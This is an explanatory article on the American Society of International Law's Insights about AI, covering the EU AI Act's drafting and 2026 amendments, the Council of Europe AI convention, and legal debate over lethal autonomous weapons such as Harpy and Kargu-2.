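# ASIL Insights on Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons

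## The ASIL Insights series and its articles on AI

ASIL Insights are short legal analyses by named authors, which the American Society of International Law publishes on its website. Most cover a recent legal development, such as a judgment, a new treaty or a vote at the United Nations, and explain what it changes. At least two Insights deal directly with artificial intelligence. Bev Townsend's *Decoding the Proposed European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* appeared in September 2021, when the EU's law on AI was still a draft. Perrin (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, argues that weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention need their own treaty.

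### The Society and how an Insight comes about

Elihu Root, then US Secretary of State, founded the American Society of International Law (ASIL) in 1906, and Congress chartered it in 1950. The charter does not make ASIL part of the government. ASIL describes itself as a nonprofit, nonpartisan, educational membership organization, and its members include judges, government representatives and students. ASIL's *Newsletter* (2025) reports well over 4,000 members in more than 100 countries.

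Each Insight begins when an expert proposes a topic to the series' editorial board. If the board accepts the topic, the Society publishes the finished text online, free for anyone to read.

Perrin's piece, which has eight pages and 21 footnotes, shows the format. He opens with a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2, 2024, defines the weapons and gives four examples, sets out the law that already applies to them, and then discusses proposals for new law. The piece ends with a short conclusion and a note on the author, a law professor at the University of British Columbia. The footnotes mainly cite UN documents, Red Cross papers, manufacturers' product pages and a campaign group's website, and none cites a law journal. The Insight came out on January 24, 2025, less than eight weeks after the vote on the resolution, which is faster than most law journals could publish. Readers can expect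 a guide to the documents more than original scholarship.

In a standing notice attached to the series, the Society says it takes no position on substantive issues, including the ones an Insight discusses. The views in an Insight are therefore its author's. The 2025 article's call for a treaty is Perrin's, and it would be wrong to attribute it to the American Society of International Law. This matters more than it would for a purely descriptive article, because governments are divided on the recommendation.

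The Society sometimes takes positions, but it does so through its president or by resolution, not by publishing an Insight. In February 2025 its president, Mélida Hodgson, declared that the international legal order was "under direct assault" and listed US government measures that she thought were undermining it, including sanctions against the International Criminal Court. The second Insight of that year, by Patricia Sellers and Adejoké Babington-Ashaye, is about one of the Society's own resolutions, on slavery and the slave trade, according to ASIL's list of titles. The Society may take positions more often in future. A planning committee that reviewed its strengths and weaknesses listed the "long-standing ethos of neutrality" among the weaknesses because it can feed an impression of irrelevance, the ASIL newsletter reported.

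An Insight is also commentary, which is not a source of law. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, contains the usual list of sources, which are treaties, custom (what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it) and general principles of law. Court decisions and the writings of leading scholars are only a "subsidiary means" of determining those rules. An Insight belongs, at best, with the scholars' writings. A lawyer who needs to know what a state must do would use it to find the treaty or resolution in the footnotes, and then cite that.

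### The Society's other publications

Several of the Society's other publications also cover new legal developments, and some have covered AI where the Insights may not have.

The ASIL publication most similar to Insights is *International Law in Brief*, a service of short news notes that ASIL says comes from the editors of *International Legal Materials*. One note, by Michael G. Bergin, Jr. in November 2023, reported a ruling that Sri Lanka's former president, prime minister and finance minister had breached the public's trust by mismanaging the economy. ASIL's *Blogs* has similar headlines, such as the European Commission making a preliminary finding against TikTok and Meta, or Mali filing a case against Algeria. These notes report new developments, while an Insight also has room to explain how a development fits with older law and whether the author thinks it adequate. *International Legal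 Materials* reproduces documents such as treaties and judgments, with brief introductions.

The Society publishes long scholarship in the *American Journal of International Law*. The lead article in the April 2025 issue (American Journal of International Law, 2025), by Pierre-Hugues Verdier on international finance, is about fifty pages long. The Journal also publishes shorter items, including *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note on an American initiative about AI and autonomy in armed forces. The Society also publishes the proceedings of its annual meeting, which include *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of International Lawmaking* (Adelmant, Sun and Streinz, 2025), on how AI may affect the making of international law.

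*AJIL Unbound*, the Journal's online companion, publishes short essays, often in groups on one question. In April 2020, some seventeen months before Townsend's Insight, it ran a symposium on how AI will affect international law. In *Introduction to the Symposium*, Deeks (2020) asked how AI will change the substance of international law and how international law may guide states when they decide whether to deploy AI. The uses she had in mind included medical diagnosis, driving, facial recognition and judicial decisions. She noted that states had been slow to make new agreements or amend old ones to keep up, though she was sure that change would come in fields including human rights and the use of force.

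Her remark about slow states probably also explains why AI appears so seldom in the Insights. The series covers legal events, and in 2020 there were few in international law on AI.

### Which Insights concern AI

The surest way to recognise an Insight is by its volume and issue number, with one volume for each year. The Society's topic pages mix Insights with other material. ASIL's *Science and Technology* page includes two books, *The Legality and Accountability of Autonomous Weapon Systems* and *Artificial Intelligence and International Economic Law*. The cyberspace page, ASIL's *Signature Topics*, includes an item on AI and Africa. "AI in IHL" appears between two 2021 Insights in an ASIL list. None of these four items has a volume or issue number, so they are not counted as Insights here.

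The subject tags are also a poor guide, since none of the tags on the Insights listed for these years is for AI. Townsend's article is tagged with Europe, human rights, and science and technology. Perrin's is tagged with human rights and the use of force, but not science and technology, even though ASIL gave that tag to an article on electric vehicle tariffs. A reader who searched by the science and technology tag would find Townsend's article but miss Perrin's.

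That leaves the titles. The table gives the result for 2021 to 2026, with the issues that the count covers.

| Year | Volume | Issues covered | Insights on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 2, 5–15, 20, 22–26 (18 of 26) | Townsend, issue 20 (September 2021) |
| 2022 | 26 | 1–5, 7, 8, 10, 14 | none |
| 2023 | 27 | all 12 | none |
| 2024 | 28 | 1, 9–12 (5 of 12) | none |
| 2025 | 29 | 1–6, 11–16 (12 of 16) | Perrin, issue 1 (January 24, 2025) |
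| 2026 | 30 | 1–5 | none |

Two of the 61 titles mention AI. The count is complete only for 2023 and leaves out the 24 volumes before 2021, so two is a minimum. The most important gap is in 2024, when the EU adopted its AI Act and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, opened a treaty on AI for signature. The series exists to explain events like these, so issues 2 to 8 of volume 28 are a likely place for a third AI Insight, if there is one. An Insight may also discuss AI without mentioning it in the title.

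Still, AI has had a small place among the titles in the count. In 2023 ASIL published two Insights on the treaty on biodiversity in the high seas, one while states were still negotiating and one after they had a text. Another Insight that year analyzed the first draft of a treaty on plastics. In 2025 at least three Insights dealt with advisory opinions on climate change, each from a different international court, judging by the titles in ASIL's lists. The strategic plan that the Society's leaders presented in early 2025 named AI among the "emerging threats" on which the Society should inform public debate, but apart from Perrin's article, none of the 2025 titles in the count is about AI.

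Two other Insights from 2021 concern digital technology but fall outside this group because they are not about rules for AI systems. In issue 14, Adina Ponta wrote about two UN reports on how states should behave in cyberspace. In issue 2, Peter Jeydel and Brian Egan asked whether TikTok and other Chinese apps fall outside IEEPA, the US statute that gives the president emergency powers over foreign commerce. TikTok relies on machine learning to choose its videos, but the article's legal question is how far the president's powers reach.

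### Treaties, soft law and the talks in Geneva

Townsend and Perrin write about rules of very different kinds, and a few legal terms are needed to follow them.

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. It binds only the states that join it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. The EU AI Act is a regulation, not a treaty. EU institutions enact regulations, which apply directly in every member state, including any whose government voted against them. When Townsend wrote, the Act was only a European Commission proposal and was not binding.

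Treaties and EU regulations are hard law, meaning they legally bind those they address. Declarations, principles and recommendations that are not legally binding are called soft law. Examples include the 2023 American declaration on military AI and General Assembly resolutions on weapons. A government that endorses the American declaration makes a political promise, and breaking that promise may damage its standing with allies but violates no law. The two labels are a weak guide to what happens in practice, because states break some treaties and keep to some declarations, and negotiators often borrow a declaration's wording when drafting a treaty.

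International humanitarian law (IHL) is the part of hard law that governs how armed conflict is conducted and protects those who take no part in it. It applies to both sides, whoever started the war. *The Law of Armed Conflict (International Humanitarian Law)*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press textbook, covers the status of combatants and civilians, the choice of weapons and targets, the protection of victims such as the wounded and prisoners of war, and enforcement. Two IHL rules come up constantly in the debate on autonomous weapons. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Proportionality is harder to automate, because deciding what is "excessive" takes judgement about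 the particular situation, and nobody has a formula for it.

A working definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force without human intervention. States have not agreed on a legal definition. Perrin reports that they widely agree that existing international law, including IHL, applies in full to such weapons. They disagree about whether those general rules are enough.

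States have argued about this mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. It has a short general part and a set of protocols, each on a type of weapon. States can add protocols, as they did in 1995 with one that bans blinding lasers, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would fit the same design. Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports ten years of talks under the convention. The talks began in 2014 as informal meetings and moved in 2017 to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite the group's name, government delegations make the decisions.

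The GGE decides by consensus, so any one state can block a text, while the General Assembly needs only a majority. Perrin's Insight opens with a resolution that the Assembly adopted by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against it and could have blocked the same text in the GGE by objecting alone.

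## The EU AI Act and the first international instruments, 2021 to 2024

ASIL published Bev Townsend's *Decoding the Proposed European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* on September 20, 2021, five months after the European Commission proposed the law. Townsend (2021) called the proposal "a valuable start" but doubted that such a broad law could work in practice. The EU changed the text considerably before adopting it in 2024 and amended it again in July 2026, so the provisions she describes may differ from those in the current Act.

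### Townsend's account of the draft

Townsend, then a research associate at the University of York, began with the shortage of binding rules. UNESCO, Google, Microsoft and others had issued ethical principles for AI, but she found such principles largely formulaic and often hard to apply. She saw three approaches among the governments that had started to make binding law.

One approach is to regulate a component of AI, such as data. Townsend cites a survey that found data privacy laws in 145 jurisdictions, and gives China's Personal Information Protection Law, due to take effect in November 2021, as a recent example. Another is to target a particular harm, and her example is a set of draft Chinese rules from August 2021 on businesses that use algorithms to exploit their customers. The EU chose to regulate AI systems in all sectors at once, which lawyers call horizontal regulation. Townsend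 thought this bolder than the alternatives but riskier, since a law that covers so much can become vague. The approaches can also apply together. For example, a company that sells AI in the EU has to follow data protection law as well as the AI Act.

The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character) and, with exceptions, real-time remote biometric identification such as facial recognition. Companies could sell high-risk systems if they met a long list of requirements. A system could be high-risk because it was a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of such a product. It could also be high-risk because it was used in an area listed in an annex, such as education, employment or law enforcement. The draft treated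 all other systems as low or minimal risk and only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for them.

Some disclosure duties applied whatever the level of risk. Providers had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine, unless it was obvious. Anyone who used a system to detect emotions or categorize people by biometric data had to tell the people exposed to it. Creators of deepfakes had to disclose that the material was artificial. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk, while Townsend lists three, because the Commission treats systems with only disclosure duties as a separate level.

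Townsend thought the draft's reach beyond the EU was crucial. The draft covered providers anywhere who put AI systems on the EU market, and users located in the EU. It also covered providers and users outside the EU if someone used the system's output in the EU. The adopted Act keeps all three rules, but calls professional users "deployers".

### An example: software that screens job applicants

Suppose a Canadian company sells a bank in Lyon a program that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. The company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act applies to the company even though it is in Canada, and would still apply if the company ran the program in Toronto and sent only the rankings to Lyon.

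The company must first determine whether the program is an AI system, since not all software is, as the European Commission points out in *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the adopted Act, a program counts as an AI system if it infers from its input how to produce its output. A model that has learned from past hiring decisions what a promising CV looks like qualifies, while a filter that follows a human-written rule to discard every application without a required licence probably does not.

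The Canadian program's use is on the high-risk list, and the Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. The adopted Act adds an exception that was not in the 2021 draft. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a common format. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasons. The exception never covers profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person. Ranking applicants is profiling, so the program is high-risk.

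The company then has the duties that Townsend described, most of which remained in the final Act. It needs systems for managing quality and risk, and it must examine its training data, because a model trained on a workforce of mostly white men may learn to give everyone else lower scores. Testing for ethnic bias can require data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law specially protects. The July amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allow providers and deployers of all AI systems to process such data to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they apply safeguards.

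The company must also write technical documentation, arrange for record-keeping and explain the system to the bank. It must design the program for human oversight, so that a recruiter can understand a ranking and overrule it. Before the sale, the company must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For hiring software, it can do this check itself.

These high-risk duties were due to bind the company from August 2, 2026, but will now start on December 2, 2027. Until then, the main constraints on the program are data protection and anti-discrimination law. But some of the Act's bans already apply. Adding a feature that reads applicants' emotions from video interviews would probably break the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, in force since February 2025.

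### How Townsend's criticisms have held up

The draft covered only software made with techniques listed in an annex, and Townsend argued that developers could evade the law by using other techniques. This was a fair reading, but the practical danger was probably small. The list included machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods, which left out little of commercial interest, and the Commission would have had the power to add to it.

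The adopted Act dropped the list. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The wording is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text. This definition closes the loophole Townsend found, but the test is vaguer because deciding what counts as inferring is harder than looking up a technique in a list.

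Companies now have a better chance of avoiding the high-risk duties through the classification of their products. Classification depends heavily on a system's intended purpose, which the provider states. The 2026 amendments increased this dependence for AI built into products. A component now has a "safety function" only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. However, a component whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component, regardless of the provider's intent.

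Townsend also criticised the draft for treating every AI system in a listed domain as high-risk, with no gradations. She overstated how much the draft covered, because the annex listed only particular uses within each domain. It included recruitment software but not, say, a chatbot that tells employees how much holiday they have left. The exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk has since narrowed the category further. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on how to classify systems, which suggests that companies still found it hard to tell which ones were high-risk.

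She was right about gradations, and the criticism still applies. The Act has a single high-risk category, so a CV-ranking program and an AI component of a surgical robot start from the same list of requirements. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission can lift individual requirements for products that other EU laws already regulate, if the other law protects people at least as well. It must specify by August 2, 2027 which systems qualify. Machinery no longer falls directly under the Act's high-risk requirements, and the Commission can write equivalent rules into machinery law, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the amendments. These changes remove duplication but don't create a middle tier. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and still thinks the Act demands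 too much of high-risk systems.

Her broadest worry was that a law covering fundamental rights, health and safety, data protection and consumer protection all at once might prove unworkable. Later events give this worry some support. The table shows when the main parts of the Act apply, based on the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

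| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure duties |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, originally due on August 2, 2026 |
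| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, originally due on August 2, 2027 |

The EU published the postponement on July 24, 2026, nine days before the first of the high-risk deadlines. The main cause was a delay in technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the Act. Without them, it has to work out for itself what requirements such as adequate data governance mean. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. National governments were also late in setting up the bodies that supervise and assess AI systems. The EU acknowledges in the preamble to the amendments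 that these delays made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

It is less clear that the law's breadth caused the delay, as Townsend's argument would require. Late standards could have delayed a narrower law too. The overlap with laws on machinery and other products is better evidence for her argument, since a law confined to one sector would have overlapped less. The bans and the rules for general-purpose models did take effect on schedule, but the high-risk duties remain untested because no provider has yet had to meet them.

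### What Townsend could not foresee

Townsend wrote fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft assigned risk according to a system's use, which suits a CV-ranking program better than a large language model, because the same language model can write poems, debug code and screen job applicants. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter that regulates general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. If the Canadian company built its program on another firm's language model, the other firm would have these duties, and the Canadian company would still have the duties for high-risk systems.

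The Commission has not yet requested standards for these models. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would.

Deepfakes are also a bigger legal problem now than in Townsend's article, which mentions them only under disclosure rules. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Users break the ban only if they set out to make such material. The Act now prohibits nine practices, whereas Townsend described three groups.

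Townsend wanted a framework flexible enough to keep up with the technology. The EU has added rules, but it needed new legislation each time.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

ASIL covered two wider instruments on AI in publications other than Insights. Neither piece argues a case at the length Townsend did.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, two months after Townsend's article. ASIL reported the adoption in a two-paragraph note that mostly lists the Recommendation's contents. The note misleadingly calls the text a "first draft", although the member states had adopted the final version.

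The Recommendation is soft law. It calls on everyone involved with an AI system, from design to retirement, to respect human rights, protect the environment and make systems more transparent. It also calls on governments to carry out ethical impact assessments, protect data and teach the public about AI. Some of the text fits Townsend's complaint about high-minded principles that are hard to apply, such as the provision that governments should ensure AI contributes to gender equality. An impact assessment is more concrete, since a ministry could require one before buying hiring software. Nearly every state is a member of UNESCO, so the Recommendation is addressed to many governments that have no AI law of their own.

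### The Council of Europe Framework Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on September 5. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international instrument on AI. States from outside Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations and can join. The Society reprinted the treaty with a short introduction.

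The Convention is hard law, but it binds only states and the EU, so companies have no direct duties under it. Each party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private firms that act for them. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the Convention's principles to companies or by taking other suitable measures, and it must declare which it has chosen. Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act. If a Norwegian ministry used the CV-ranking program, the Convention would cover it directly. The bank in Lyon would have duties only under the AI Act, and those for such software do not start until December 2027.

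Earlier drafts were stricter. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published versions and found that those of 2022 and early 2023 covered public and private actors alike and gave people specific rights, such as human review of a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped both features. Some critics blame the United States and other non-members for diluting the text, but this is hard to establish because the states negotiated in confidence. Stoyanova thinks the treaty is more abstract than the AI Act because it is a framework for states, and that human rights law can give its principles content. She does not consider it weak simply because it lacks the Act's risk categories. Her view is plausible, but it leaves a lot to later interpretation by governments and courts.

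The Convention also bears on Townsend's question of whether the AI Act would become a global "gold standard". Eunews reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, greeted the signing with the words "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global". The treaty only partly supports her claim. Its definition of AI is close to the Act's, but both follow one that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, revised in 2023. The treaty lacks the Act's most distinctive parts, its list of high-risk uses and its product checks. The Act still has effects worldwide because foreign companies must follow it when they sell in the EU, but that does not mean other lawmakers are copying it.

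The Convention had 21 signatories in October 2026. The latest, Albania, signed in June. Fifteen signatories are members of the Council of Europe, and the others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Higher totals, such as 37 in January 2025, count each of the EU's 27 members separately. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, which it did on May 15, 2026.

The Convention enters into force about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The Convention is therefore not in force in December 2026. Even if four more signatories had ratified in November, the three-month wait would not have ended.

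When the treaty enters into force, a party will not have to apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence. The AI Act likewise excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so neither instrument regulates autonomous weapons.

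## January 2025: Benjamin Perrin's case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Perrin's Insight covers the weapons that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty leave out. He argues that states need a dedicated treaty on autonomous weapons because the existing law restricting them is too general and too weakly enforced. The article is a useful summary of the law, but he presents some proposals as rules, and his one example of an autonomous attack is less certain than he suggests.

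### The General Assembly vote

Perrin begins with the General Assembly's resolution of December 2024, which passed by 166 votes to 3. According to the United Nations, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) lists the 15 abstainers, which included China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. Perrin then describes four weapons, three of them from countries that did not vote for the resolution: Russia, Israel and Türkiye.

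Perrin sees the vote as a sign of growing momentum towards a treaty. The majority was large, but the Assembly asked for little in the resolution. He notes that the resolution mentions a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), this approach appears only in the preamble, where the Assembly notes the Secretary-General's repeated calls for such a treaty. The Assembly decided to hold two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025 and asked the GGE in Geneva to finish its existing task, preferably by the end of that year.

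That task was to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". States had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, as *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Article 36, points out. Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reported regret that the resolution allowed only two days and did not focus more explicitly on new rules. A government could vote for this text without wanting a treaty, so the 166 votes are not a measure of support for one.

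### The definition and the four weapons

Perrin uses the working definition of LAWS, which depends on whether a weapon can attack without human intervention. He sorts weapons by what people do after activation. A semi-autonomous weapon can find a target but attacks only when a person authorises it, so the human is "in the loop". A supervised autonomous weapon attacks without authorisation, while a human "on the loop" watches and can override it. A fully autonomous weapon operates with no human authorisation, supervision or intervention, which leaves the human "out of the loop". Perrin counts supervised and fully autonomous weapons as LAWS.

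His four examples are:

- Phalanx, made by Raytheon in the United States, which defends ships against missiles and aircraft and can also shoot down rockets and mortar rounds over land.
- Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, a drone that circles an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Weapons that wait over an area like this are called loitering munitions.
- Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition that can find and hit a target autonomously and send back video.
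- Kargu, a small attack drone with rotors, made by the Turkish company STM.

The descriptions come mostly from the product pages of the weapons' makers, who have an obvious interest in making impressive claims. They also describe what a weapon can do, while the typology depends on how somebody uses it. An operator can fly the Kargu-2 by hand or let it steer itself by machine vision, so the same drone can belong to different categories at different times. Perrin calls Harpy fully autonomous but does not classify the other three. Phalanx is usually a supervised weapon, since militaries keep a human operator who can stop it.

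The definition is also wider than Perrin's introduction suggests. He attributes the arrival of LAWS to advances in artificial intelligence, robotics, sensors and data processing. But Harpy dates from the 1980s and only has to recognise radar emissions. Even a landmine fits the definition, because it goes off without anyone choosing the victim. A treaty banning everything the definition covers would prohibit defences that navies have relied on for decades, which helps explain the appeal of two tiers.

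### What existing law requires, and of whom

Perrin summarises the law that already applies, mainly IHL. The rule of distinction protects civilians and also soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to continue. Under the rule on precautions, which applies alongside distinction and proportionality, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

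Perrin phrases all of these as requirements on the weapon. He writes that LAWS "must be capable of distinguishing" civilians from combatants, determining whether harm would be excessive, and cancelling an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) places the duties on people. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that machines may perform technical tasks, but a person must judge whether an attack is lawful and remains accountable for that judgement. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, excerpted in the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, commanders are also to employ such systems in accordance with the law of war.

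Perrin's wording would make Harpy unlawful everywhere, because Harpy cannot weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. In the ICRC's view, a commander may launch it after judging that every strike it could make would be lawful. Perrin's wording could also be too permissive. A machine that weighed proportionality well would pass his test, but the ICRC would still want a person to decide. He probably intended neither result, since his list also includes human control and judgement, and accountability for operators and commanders.

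The ICRC's version is demanding in practice. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger it, or exactly when, so must consider every possible strike over the whole area and period of operation. This is easiest for objects such as warships and military radars, which are military by nature and stay that way. It is harder for civilian trucks, because one becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but a similar truck nearby may be full of fleeing families. It is hardest for people, because to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one preparing to fire.

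Not everyone accepts that IHL requires human judgement in each attack. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describe two readings of the law. Under the first, an army may use any mix of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful. Under the second, people must also make certain evaluations. They found no general answer in IHL to how much human involvement is required.

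A serious argument for the effects-based reading is that soldiers make mistakes too. A 2013 UN report by Christof Heyns, excerpted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, raised the possibility that states would have a duty to use machines if these complied with IHL better than people. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out the critics' reply that the technology itself prevents such weapons from satisfying distinction. The treaty text supports the ICRC's position on who bears the duties, because it addresses many of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it does not settle how much those people may leave to a machine.

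Perrin also discusses the weapons reviews required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the article, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether its use would break international law. The reviewer has to be able to predict the weapon's behaviour, and the ICRC wants a new review if machine learning later changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Perrin writes that "States must" carry out these checks, but the article binds only parties to the Protocol. Three of the four weapons he discusses come from the United States, Israel and Türkiye, which are not parties, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

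The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, provides that where treaties are silent, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in war. Perrin takes this to mean that LAWS "can only be used ethically", and adds that handing life-and-death decisions to machines may violate this requirement. The clause does not clearly go that far, since lawyers disagree about whether it can prohibit a weapon by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules.

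### Six uses that Perrin says are already illegal

Perrin concludes from these rules that the law already prohibits the use of LAWS in six situations. His footnote cites the GGE's rolling text of November 8, 2024, and a GGE paper on existing law, but neither shows that states agree with his list. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the paper on existing law as a background paper by the group's chair. The rolling text was the chair's attempt to combine many proposals, and according to the United Nations report on the 2024 session, the chair presented it on the understanding that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". In August 2026, ICRC (2026) was still commenting on prohibitions in a draft GGE report.

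Most of the list has better support elsewhere, as the Harpy, one of Perrin's examples, shows. The Harpy is fully autonomous because nobody supervises it after launch. Suppose an air force sends one for an hour over a desert where the enemy has an air-defence battery and no civilians live.

| Perrin's situation | Standing in law | Harpy over the desert |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon cannot comply with IHL | Settled | It can comply here |
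| It is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering | Settled | No, it seeks radar signals |
| It targets civilians or civilian objects | Settled | No, the radar is military |
| Users cannot anticipate and control it | Follows from settled rules, but the necessary degree of foresight is unclear | Probably not, given the small area and short time |
| People use it without human control and judgement, depending on the context | Disputed | Depends on whether judgement before launch is enough |
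| Users intend or expect widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage | Binding on parties to Additional Protocol I; the United States disputes a wider rule | No |

If the air force sends the same Harpy over a city, the answers change. Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, and in that time the enemy could drive its radar into a residential street. The commander would have to foresee this before launch, because nobody could call the drone back. The attack could easily be indiscriminate or disproportionate. Harpy is fully autonomous in both cases, so the typology is little help in judging whether a particular use is lawful.

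Human control is the difficult entry. In the desert, people have chosen the area, the time and the type of target, but nobody watches the drone afterwards. Those choices are enough control if only effects matter. The ICRC wants new rules that require supervision and a way to intervene, or a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism where necessary. Perrin avoids the question of how much control is required by writing "depending on the context". He also lists a lack of human control as already prohibited, although Boulanin and colleagues identify this issue as central to the dispute.

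### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Perrin writes that a UN panel "stated in March 2020" that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2 to attack militias autonomously. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) issued its report a year later, on March 8, 2021, as his footnote shows. In March 2020, the government announced the offensive that the panel was describing.

The panel's wording is also more ambiguous than Perrin's. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters loyal to Khalifa Haftar, the government's opponent. The "or" makes it unclear which weapons carried out which attacks. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. This strongly suggests autonomous use, but the panel identified no particular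 attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target.

The panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. In an article for The Verge that Rešlová reprints, James Vincent took a reference to "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's forces, but in the panel's text the phrase more naturally refers to those forces' air-defence systems. Vincent's experts disagreed about whether the Kargu-2 had been used autonomously. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied autonomous targeting, while Jack McDonald of King's College London said "we don't necessarily know if it was."

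STM has denied that the drone can strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But the company's own marketing described onboard machine learning for use against targets including vehicles and people. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, a legal commentary from West Point, refers to a "possible use" of autonomous weapons, which is a fairer summary than Perrin's. He mentions STM's objection but not the uncertainty in the panel's report.

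### Missing rules or weak enforcement?

Perrin concludes that "gaps in specificity and enforcement" call for a treaty. He draws on an October 2023 appeal (one of his footnotes misdates it to 2024) by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president. They asked states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, and warned that without specific rules too much would depend on each state's interpretation. They wanted to prohibit some autonomous weapons, such as those that target people without human involvement, and to limit where, when and for how long armies may use others.

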